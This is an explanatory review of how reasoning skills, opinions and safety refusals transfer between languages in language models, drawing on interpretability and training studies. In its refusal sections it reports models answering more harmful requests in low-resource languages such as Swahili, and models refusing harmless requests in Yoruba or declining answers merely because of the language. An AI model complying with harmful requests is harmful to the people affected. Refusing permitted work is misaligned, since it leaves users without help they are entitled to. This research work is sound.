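# How values and reasoning carry over between languages in language models

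## What does it mean for a value or a skill to carry over between languages?

People use large language models in hundreds of languages, but the training that teaches a model to reason and behave well happens mostly in English. Researchers therefore ask how much of that training takes effect in other languages, and whether reasoning and values carry over to the same extent.

Cross-lingual transfer is a change in a model's behaviour in one language caused by training in another. Suppose a developer tunes a model, using only English examples, to solve equations step by step and to decline dangerous requests, such as one for a poison recipe. If a school then uses the model in Swahili, the skill and the refusal may both carry over, or only one of them, or neither. For example, the model might solve the equations correctly but also supply the recipe.

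Developers have reason to care which it is. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models' conduct to be "safe and beneficial across all circumstances", which include conversations in Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably.

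### Training, and what happens inside a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of raw documents, which contains far more text in some languages than in others. English is a high-resource language, one with much text available for training, and Swahili is a low-resource one. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, classify a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Swahili falls below that threshold.

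Developers then use post-training to shape the model's behaviour or skills. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of when models acquire their values, describes the usual order. The model first learns to imitate curated answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then learns from pairs of answers, one marked better, to favour the better kind, which is called preference tuning. For mathematics and logic, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times (eight in *GRPO Beyond English* by Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a program checks each final answer, and the training reinforces the correct attempts. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. The language it uses for this is the reasoning language, which can differ from the input language, the language of the question.

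A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through layers, each of which revises it. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. Some neurons may respond only to German, but most properties that matter here are spread over many neurons, so researchers look for a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which a property increases.

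Aziz and colleagues ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model, averaged the activations at the last token for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction that points from harmless to harmful. Any new prompt can then be scored by how far it lies along that direction. If a direction computed from English prompts also separates harmful from harmless Swahili prompts, the model represents harmfulness similarly in both languages. Researchers have evidence for a shared space, where the same meaning has nearly the same internal representation in different languages, but they disagree about how far it extends.

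### Three things that all go by the name of values

A reasoning skill is the ability to reach checkable correct answers through several steps, as in mathematics or logic. A value disposition is a model's stable tendency to favour some answers or conduct over others when correctness alone does not decide between them. Neither definition depends on whether a model believes or cares about anything. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to 700,000 conversations with Claude. It counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence the answer to a subjective request, judging from the answers alone. About 44 per cent of the conversations were subjective enough to qualify.

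A model's values may not be stable. Theories of human values assume that values hold steady across situations, but *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports evidence against assuming the same of models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and treats a model's values as a probability distribution that context can shift. A model can still have dispositions on this view, since even a loaded die has a stable tendency. But one answer per language is weak evidence of a model's disposition, just as one throw is weak evidence that a die is loaded.

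Researchers use the word "values" for at least three things. The first is opinions and moral verdicts on contested matters, such as whether work is a duty towards society or whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The second is manner, which is how a model treats the person it is answering. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* places Claude's answers on scales such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution. In its example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of the plan's quality. The third is refusal of harmful requests, usually measured by the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

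The same standard does not suit all three. A developer wants the poison recipe withheld in every language. No comparable standard exists for how warm an answer in Hindi should be, and Anthropic is not sure how much of the variation it found is desirable, because languages carry different conversational norms. Manner can also affect how a model refuses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that government AI institutes jointly ran on two models in ten languages. When refusing in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models still withheld what the user had asked for but tended to avoid a blunt no, which the testers attributed to politeness.

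### The transfer ratio

For a skill, one fraction expresses how much carries over:

transfer ratio from A to B = (gain in B from training in A) ÷ (gain in B from training in B)

Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of Swahili problems. After training on 1,000 other Swahili problems, it solves 60 per cent, a gain of 20 points. A second copy of the original model trains on 1,000 English problems instead and then solves 50 per cent of the Swahili set, a gain of 10 points. The ratio of the gains is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, so English training helped half as much as Swahili training. In actual results from Dobler and colleagues, the gain in Swahili was 17.3 points from English training and 32.2 from Swahili training, a ratio of about 0.54.

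The measured transfer depends on the denominator. If the English-trained copy also rose from 80 to 90 per cent in English, dividing its Swahili gain by its English gain would give 10 ÷ 10, which would look like perfect transfer in the same experiment. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) includes this second kind of ratio and an index built on relative gains. The index becomes unstable when starting accuracy is low, because a rise from 2 to 4 per cent counts as a doubling.

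Buitrago, Pareras and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks*, formally define the ratio for models that process speech. They start with a batch of training data in the target language, then add either a second batch in that language or an equal batch in another. A ratio of 1 means that the added data in the other language helped as much as the added data in the target language. A ratio between 0 and 1 means that it helped less, above 1 that it helped more, and below 0 that it made performance worse. The ratio is meaningful only if adding target-language data helps, and it is noisy when that data helps only slightly.

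Their results show that it is risky to guess which skills will carry over between languages. Telling male from female speakers and verifying a speaker's identity both look like tasks that should not depend on language. In tests across 44 languages using the same pretrained network, data from another language helped tell male from female speakers in practically every language pairing, but improved identity verification in only about 9 per cent of pairings.

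A newer model may score higher in Swahili simply because it is better at everything, so a rising score is not evidence of better transfer either. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) compares accuracy in source and target languages across many models and finds that the two rise together almost in a straight line.

This scheme fits values badly because a gain requires a standard for which answers are better. An answer key provides that standard for equations, but there is none for whether work is a duty towards society, an example from *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026). A model might agree in English and disagree in German without being wrong in either. Labat and colleagues call a model that answers alike in every language a polyglot, and one whose answer depends on the language a multitude. They measure consistency, the share of a model's answers that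 match its most frequent one, by putting each question in 5,760 versions that vary the language, the order of the options and other details that should not matter. Even the most consistent model gave its most frequent answer, out of five options, only 59 per cent of the time. To show that language affects the answers, a difference between languages therefore has to be larger than the variation caused by reordering the options alone.

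A model's answers can also be consistent across languages and still be wrong. A model that endorsed cruelty in all eight languages tested would get a perfect consistency score, and so would one that always chose "neither agree nor disagree".

Consistency between languages does not show that anything has carried over. A model could have separate opinions for each language that agree by coincidence or as an artefact of training, as Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) point out in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*. They therefore tune a model towards the political left or right in English and then ask it questions in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The gain in each language is the model's movement towards the side that the tuning favoured. A transfer ratio for German would also need the gain from tuning in German as its denominator, but they tuned only in English.

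Refusal is the easier case because developers decide in advance which requests a model should decline and which it should answer. A refusal can therefore be right or wrong, roughly as the answer to a sum can.

### Reading, computing, writing, and the comprehension confound

A model can handle languages differently when it reads the question, in the computation that follows, or when it writes the answer. These three stages are sometimes visible in the chain of thought. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that restate a Swahili problem in English, reason in English and then answer in Swahili. In the paper's example, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote that the question was confusing, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and got the answer wrong.

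On an easy set of mathematics problems, the same model scored 96.5 per cent in English and 29.3 per cent in Swahili. When Kang and colleagues placed a correct English translation of each problem at the start of the model's reasoning, the Swahili score rose to 88.0 per cent. The gap between the first two scores therefore mostly reflects difficulty understanding Swahili rather than poor reasoning in it.

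A model that misreads a language will look less able and less safe in it, even if its skills and values have carried over intact. This is the comprehension confound. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 22.9, 38.6 and 86.2 per cent of harmful requests in Swahili. When a model answers such a request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and failed to refuse. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, which is the reason for measuring activations as well. The confound also affects measurements of opinion, because a model that misreads a survey question answers more or less at random, and a random answer can be mistaken for a different opinion.

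A model can also seem safer than it is because it misunderstands requests. One of the three models refused 43.5 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 22.9 per cent in Swahili, but it barely distinguished them from harmless requests in Yoruba, of which it refused 39.8 per cent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi, from four smaller models, that had passed as harmless. Only 40 per cent were genuine refusals. In just over half, the model had declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For larger models, genuine refusals were at 70 per cent or more in every language. Kenyan testers in the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe also saw a model misunderstand a request in Swahili. When asked what to do about a hacked tax account, it explained how to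 view past transactions.

Having a model write its answers also distorts results. In one Japanese test from that exercise, 62 per cent of the outputs were in English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed options, so no grader has to judge its prose, but this method does not correct for misreading.

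### The competing hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that reasoning skills and values both rest on representations shared by all languages. If so, English training should change a model's behavior in Swahili nearly as much as Swahili training would, and good translation should close most of the remaining gap. The opposite hypothesis is that both are language-specific, so English training should have little effect in Swahili. For reasoning, a transfer ratio of 0.54 rules out the extreme version of this second hypothesis, in which nothing transfers.

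Reasoning might also carry over between languages while values do not. An equation means the same thing in every language, but the people who wrote the Hindi and English pretraining documents may well disagree about family duty or manners. The school in Mombasa would then get competent algebra, along with opinions, and perhaps refusals, that the English tuning had little influence on.

Another possibility is that pretraining and post-training affect values differently. A model would learn different values in each language during pretraining, because the documents in each language reflect different values. Post-training would then shift its values in all languages at once, even if the examples were in English. If so, a model's answers should differ between languages before post-training, and post-training in English should shift them by similar amounts in every language. Anthropic suggests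 a less uniform version, in which training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, argue that values can carry over between languages better than reasoning does. They took a model that had trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and post-trained two copies of it in English, one on programming and one on general helpfulness. The programming copy showed more compassion, by 32 points on English questions and 26 on questions in other languages. It also led by 25.5 points on a test of general moral reasoning in English, but that lead vanished once the test included Malay and Hindi. This contrast between values and reasoning is weaker than it looks, partly because the moral reasoning test had no checkable answers and was graded by another model, so it measured something nearer to a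 value disposition than to a reasoning skill. Much of the lead also probably vanished because the programming copy wrote in Hindi more often. It replied in Hindi to 60 per cent of the Hindi questions, compared with 23 per cent for the other copy, and both copies scored worse when they wrote in Hindi.

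## Do language models use the same internal representations for every language?

To a large extent they do, but mainly in the middle layers. The usual account divides the processing into three phases. Suppose a model has to complete the French version of 'The opposite of "small" is'. The early layers process the text in a way specific to French, joining the fragments of *contraire* into one word and picking up cues about the language. The middle layers then compute the idea of largeness, using representations that the English or Chinese version would also activate. The late layers turn that idea into the French word *grand*.

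Researchers still dispute whether representations in the middle layers are closer to English than to other languages, and how much information about the input language remains there. They disagree partly because their methods measure different things.

### Reading the middle layers as words

To predict the next token, a model takes the activations at its last layer, written h, and multiplies them by a large table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, U. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

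probabilities of the next token = softmax(U × h)

A language model's last step turns a list of activations into a predicted word. The list has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step to a middle layer and see which word that layer would produce. This method is called the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, *fleur*, for the model to translate. The prompt contained no English. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens produced nothing intelligible for the first 40, where the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to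 layer 70, the English word "flower" dominated. The Chinese word replaced it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as representing concepts. On this reading, the concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much more English in training, and the lens shows "flower" because it can only output tokens and that is the nearest one. The researchers thought it too simple to say that the model translates into English, works there and translates back. They measured how closely the activations line up with the directions that stand for output words, on a scale where a typical word would score 100 per cent. The middle layers scored only about 20 per cent, so the lens could not show much of what they contained.

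Results from the lens can also be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, because training does not prepare the middle layers to be read this way, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns. The lens also shows what a researcher can decode from a layer, which may not be what causes the model's answer. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) therefore treats its own lens results as "suggestive rather than causal".

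### Do the middle layers work in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger claim, that models make key decisions in a representation space closest to English. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared through the lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, its middle layers produced the English words "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalents appeared for the French articles. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of the four models, to 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which supports 23 languages.

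They also tested whether these representations influence what a model writes by steering it. To steer a model towards love, for example, a researcher computes a steering vector, the direction from "hate" to "love", and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. Steering vectors made from English text worked better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, the vector's source language should have made little difference.

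This is good evidence of a bias towards English, but weaker evidence that the models work in English. A model might simply form a cleaner representation of a topic in the language it knows best, and the vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar anyway. Another experiment in the same paper fits a shared space better. It starts from the idea that an activation might be a sum of two parts:

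activation for "the capital of Canada" = part for Ottawa + part for English

If a model represents a fact separately from the language it is stated in, its representation of the fact in Dutch would have the same part for the fact as in other languages and a different part for the language. Schut and colleagues blended the activations for the same fact in two languages, and the models answered about as accurately as they did in each language separately. Blending mostly changed the language of the answer.

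If the bias comes from the training data, models trained on other mixtures should show other languages in their middle layers. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on 54 translation tasks. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 showed mainly English until the final layers, while a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese showed mainly Chinese. Aya-23-8B, trained on a more balanced mixture, showed several languages at once in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest, so balanced training had weakened the bias but not removed it.

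A model that processes audio gave a similar result. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that on recordings and prompts entirely in English, 52.6 per cent of the top words in the middle layers were English and 38.5 per cent were Chinese. The Chinese words suggest that the model does not work only in English. On one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at the same time.

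The preference for English still appears in recent work. In an English-to-Norwegian Nynorsk example from *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), common English function words held about 1 per cent of the probability at layer 16, 47 per cent at layer 22 and 3 per cent at layer 33. For Russian and Chinese, the target script began to appear only at layer 24. A causal method called patching gave similar results to the lens.

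In patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) patched activations between translation prompts. If activations copied from a prompt about clouds make the model write the word for "cloud" in the second prompt's language, they carried the concept without determining the output language. According to *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), which reviews this work, researchers can change the concept and the language independently.

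### Tracing features through the layers

Patching shows that the middle layers carry a concept, but it doesn't show how the model uses it. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features represent a recognisable concept, such as smallness, and each feature can contribute to any later layer. Researchers can then draw a graph of which features activate which others, and test it by changing those features in the original model.

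In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions.

The interventions are more convincing than the count. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in three languages. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the answer's language but not its meaning. The synonym features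 had to be about four times their normal strength to change the answer, but this threshold was similar in all three languages.

To see how general the pattern was, the researchers also ran translated paragraphs through the model. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to a language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of features than a smaller model did, and the gap between the two models was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

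"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" takes a position on English close to that of Wendler and colleagues. The features in the middle layers are multilingual, but English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese words, which depend more on additional language-specific features. These findings come from selected examples. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly.

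### Does a shared space need English?

Claude and Llama both learned from a great deal of English, so neither can show whether a shared space would form without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20 to 90 per cent. They gave each transcoder feature a multilingual score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

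multilingual score = −Σ p log p, scaled to run from 0 to 1

Here p is the share of the feature's activity that falls in a given language, and the sum runs over the five languages. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds equally to only two scores about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, followed the same curve, and its scores peaked in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore form without a dominant language, English or otherwise.

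Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture. The evidence for this is thinner, because the pattern was absent from their 4-layer models and their 12-layer models have only about 178 million parameters, though the researchers found the same pattern in the larger Llama-3.2-1B. The training mixture still mattered, as the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent when the share of English grew.

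The same study examined how a model turns a shared concept into a word in a particular language. A few features in the late layers were active on at least half of all tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and inserted those of another, words in the second language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but switching languages completely usually took further changes. English had fewer such features when it dominated the training data, which fits its role as the default output language.

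A model also has to be trained on several languages to develop a shared space. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared how often English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts with how often mismatched pairs do. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English, and larger in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

### Language remains detectable throughout

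*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) shows that Llama-3.2-1B keeps information about the input language in every layer, although the three-phase picture can suggest that a model discards it in the middle and restores it at the end. Martins and Dunn took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the model's activations for each language to get a central point. In the first, middle and last layers, about 98 to 99 per cent of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were nearest to the centre for their own language. A simple classifier could also identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in from any of the 16 layers, scoring 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and never below 0.88.

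Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organising the activations, even in the middle of the model, but their test does not quite establish this. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of the content from each language's centre, so even a small but consistent shift for each language could make nearly every sentence fall nearest to its own language's centre. If activations are the sum of a part for meaning and a part for language, as Schut and colleagues proposed, the classifier would score highly even though the languages share concepts. Martins and Dunn accept that their results do not rule out shared concepts.

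### Shared neurons and language neurons

Other researchers look for individual neurons that matter for one language or for many, usually by switching a neuron off and checking which languages the model handles worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, ran this test on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They define a neuron as a row or column of a model's parameters. They call a neuron shared if removing it significantly changes the model's output in all six languages, and exclusive if it matters for a language but not for all six. A neuron that matters only for French and German would therefore count as exclusive, so the label is a little misleading.

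Each group made up about 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons. Within a model series, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next, and so did scores on multilingual tests. The average correlation between the two was 0.92. Switching off a shared neuron did about as much damage as switching off an exclusive one in early models such as LLaMA-1 and Qwen1.5, but often several orders of magnitude more in the Qwen2.5 models. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation cannot show that sharing neurons made them better at other languages.

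In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) studied three sizes of BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, at successive stages of pretraining. For each language, they found the 50 neurons that carried the most information about a grammatical property, such as singular or plural. They also tuned the models on English examples and tested them in other languages. Transfer tended to be better when languages shared more of these neurons, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72 for individual language pairs. At one stage in each of the two smaller models, the overlap almost vanished and performance in other languages fell to about chance. Performance in English also fell, so a broader training failure may have caused both changes.

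The results also depend on how researchers identify the neurons. Earlier methods counted a neuron as active only when its value was positive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of each neuron's values in seven languages and selects neurons whose values in one language, or a small group of languages, barely overlap with their values in the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the neurons it selected for a language harmed the model's performance in that language up to 4.9 times as much per neuron as disabling those selected by an earlier method.

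The new method also found English neurons with a measurable effect, which the two earlier methods in the comparison did not. Most of these neurons had negative average values on English text. Chinese had almost no neurons of its own, since about 93 per cent of its language neurons also served other languages, most often Japanese, with which it shares many characters. Neurons therefore do not divide neatly into universal and single-language ones.

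When the researchers disabled one language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 9.4 points in that language but only 0.2 points in the others. The experiment does not show whether the model got worse at reading the question, working out the answer or writing it.

### A shared concept does not guarantee shared behaviour

Shared representations allow training in one language to affect the others. The synonym features that Lindsey and colleagues took from an English prompt also changed the answers in French and Chinese, so English post-training that alters such features should affect both languages too. But post-training could equally alter the links between English-specific features and the output, in which case the change might affect only English.

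The links from a shared concept can also differ in strength, as they do for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A weaker link from harmfulness to refusal could explain why a model detects the harm in a Swahili request but still answers it.

Opinions leave even more room for differences between languages, because a shared concept of family duty does not determine how much weight duty should get against a person's own wishes. A model can learn a different answer for each language, since the language of the question is still detectable in every layer and can affect the answer.

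## Does reasoning trained in one language improve reasoning in others?

Training a model to reason in one language usually improves its reasoning in others. A model trained on puzzles in English also gets better at solving them in German, Thai and Swahili, although it improves in Swahili only about half as much as it would if trained in Swahili. The effect depends heavily on the training method and on what the model could do beforehand. In some experiments, training in one language eliminated a skill in another.

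### Rewarding answers instead of imitating solutions

Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of a worked solution more probable. If the solutions are in German, the model learns to write German explanations along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts and only the final answer has to be right, so the training doesn't prescribe any wording.

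The reinforcement learning experiments below all use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. In the simple version that Dobler and colleagues used, each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives the correct attempts an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a model may never solve a problem in Telugu that it sometimes solves in English.

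### A matrix of training and test languages

Dobler and colleagues at Apple avoided this problem by using puzzles that a program generates at adjustable difficulty. Each type of puzzle started at its easiest level. It became harder when the model got more than 70 per cent of its last 32 attempts right, and easier when the model got fewer than 10 per cent right. The researchers trained the model on 62 types, including arithmetic, logic, mazes and small sudokus, and kept 30 others for testing.

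The experiments used nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained separately in each of eleven languages, on 32,000 problems per run. A correct answer earned a bonus if it followed the required format, and another if the model had reasoned in a chosen language. In the main results, that language was English, whatever the language of the question, so "training in Swahili" mostly means reasoning in English about Swahili problems.

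The table shows the nine models' average gains, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the types they were trained on. The last column is the first gain divided by the second.

| Test language | Gain from English training | Gain from training in the test language | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 0.87 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 27.5 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 26.8 | 0.80 |
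| Thai | 22.6 | 28.6 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 21.1 | 26.9 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 0.75 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 0.54 |

English training helped a lot even in Swahili, the language with the lowest ratio. Before training, the nine models solved an average of 17 per cent of the Swahili puzzles. English training doubled that, and Swahili training brought it to about 49 per cent. Some of the extra gain from Swahili training may come from the models reading Swahili better rather than reasoning better, but these scores can't show how much.

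Transfer in the opposite direction, from Swahili to English, fits that interpretation. Swahili training raised English scores by 20.4 points, 79% of the 25.9-point gain from English training. The models already read English well, so they had less to gain from training on problems written in English.

English was often not the best language to train in. Spanish training improved French scores by 24.6 points, only one point less than French training did. Training in German, Thai and Telugu improved Swahili scores by 19.4, 19.6 and 20.5 points, more than English training did. One possible reason is that training on English problems gives a model no practice in reasoning in English about a question in another language, while training on German or Thai problems does. Training on a mix of all eleven languages raised scores in Korean, which was not in the mix, by 26.6 points, but it helped each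 of the eleven less than training in that language alone.

Since most of these models reasoned in English, the matrix might only show that models can apply reasoning skills learned in English to questions in many languages. Other runs suggest that the transfer does not depend on English. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on Bengali problems with a bonus for reasoning in Bengali, gained an average of 39.1 points across 14 test languages, compared with 43.2 points from English training. When questions were not in their training language, models trained to reason in the language of the question reasoned in their training language about half the time and in the question's language about a third of the time.

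The gains were smaller on the 30 types of puzzle that the models had not trained on, but a larger share of the gains carried over between languages. English training raised Chinese scores by 8.5 points and Chinese training raised them by 8.9, a ratio of 0.96. The ratio was 1.00 for German and 0.80 for Swahili. Russian training raised French scores slightly more than French training did. Much of the advantage of training in the test language therefore probably came from learning details of the practised puzzles, such as the wording of their instructions, while the skills that the models could apply to new puzzles were less tied to a language. The exact ratios on new puzzles deserve little weight, though, because the differences are often under a point and the researchers ran each training only once.

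### Training in one language can damage another

The averages hide some severe losses. Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained for reasoning, solved 39.1 per cent of a set of harder mathematics problems in English before training on Swahili puzzles and 1.3 per cent afterwards. Its score on easier English problems barely moved from about 96 per cent.

Training on English puzzles did much less harm than training on puzzles in other languages. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the harder problems by 4.2 points, averaged over all test languages, while training in any other single language lowered it by 17.8 to 27.9 points. Including some English did not prevent a large drop, as training on a mix of eleven languages lowered the score by 22.4 points.

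A second kind of damage appeared on puzzles that contain English text even when the instructions are in another language, such as sorting English words or spelling them backwards. Swahili training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on these puzzles by 19.2 points when the instructions were in English, but raised it by 6.6 points when they were in Swahili. Telugu training also lowered the score substantially, while English training raised it slightly.

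The reasoning language mattered too. When Gemma-3-4b was trained on Bengali problems, its average score on tests unlike its training puzzles rose by 5.8 points if the training rewarded reasoning in English and fell by 2.4 points if it rewarded reasoning in Bengali. The same model did not collapse when trained on Swahili, so training on a low-resource language does not reliably harm performance, even when the model reasons in that language.

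The three Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained got better at the harder mathematics in these experiments. Their scores had started below 5 per cent on average, so they could hardly fall. The largest losses were in the Qwen3 models that had already learned to solve such problems. Dobler and colleagues do not establish the cause. They had left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and they think restoring it might reduce the losses but also the gains.

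A good transfer ratio on the tasks a model was trained on is therefore not enough to show that training improved the model overall. A team that trained Qwen3-4B on Swahili puzzles and tested it only on those puzzles would see improvement in all 14 languages, but would miss that the model had lost nearly all its ability to solve hard math problems in English.

### Do worked solutions transfer as well?

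In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to imitate worked solutions with training it by reinforcement learning. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small pretrained model, on mathematics problems in English, Chinese or German. The main test was a set of school mathematics problems in ten languages, on which the model averaged 31.8 per cent before this training.

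Imitating English solutions raised the average to 45.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning on English problems raised it to 62.7. The difference was larger with German problems, where imitation reached 46.3 per cent and reinforcement learning 71.5. Reinforcement learning scored higher in every test language, but neither method improved Swahili much. The best Swahili score among these copies was 15.9 per cent, from reinforcement learning in German.

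The transfer ratio shows how much of this lead comes from better transfer. With imitation, English training produced 0.72 of the gain in German that German training did, and 0.60 of the gain in Chinese that Chinese training did. With reinforcement learning, the ratios were 0.79 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. A larger share of the gain carried over with reinforcement learning, but most of the difference came from larger gains overall. In German, for example, English training added 17.2 points through imitation and 37.3 through reinforcement learning.

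Training a model to imitate English mathematics solutions could also lower its scores in other subjects. On science questions in English, Chinese and German, imitation cut the average score from 20.6 to 9.8 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 26.2. Imitation sometimes did better than reinforcement learning, however. On a harder mathematics test in German, the copy trained by imitation scored 56.0 per cent and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 50.9.

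*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* also reports better transfer from reinforcement learning across a range of published models, especially in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Those models also differ in their starting points and training data, so this comparison only weakly supports the result of the controlled experiment.

To find the source of the advantage, Huang and colleagues tested a third method. They sampled solutions from the German copy that reinforcement learning had improved, kept the correct ones, and trained a fresh copy to imitate them. This copy averaged 66.8 per cent, which closed about four-fifths of the gap between ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation can evidently transfer well when the solutions resemble what the model would write itself. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because it produced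 the model that wrote those solutions.

The same experiments suggest that English may be a poor choice of training language. Even on English problems, the German-trained copy scored 91.0 per cent and the English-trained one 85.8 per cent. With a second base model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, German training again gave a higher average than English training, 69.9 against 64.6 per cent, but English training gave better results on English problems.

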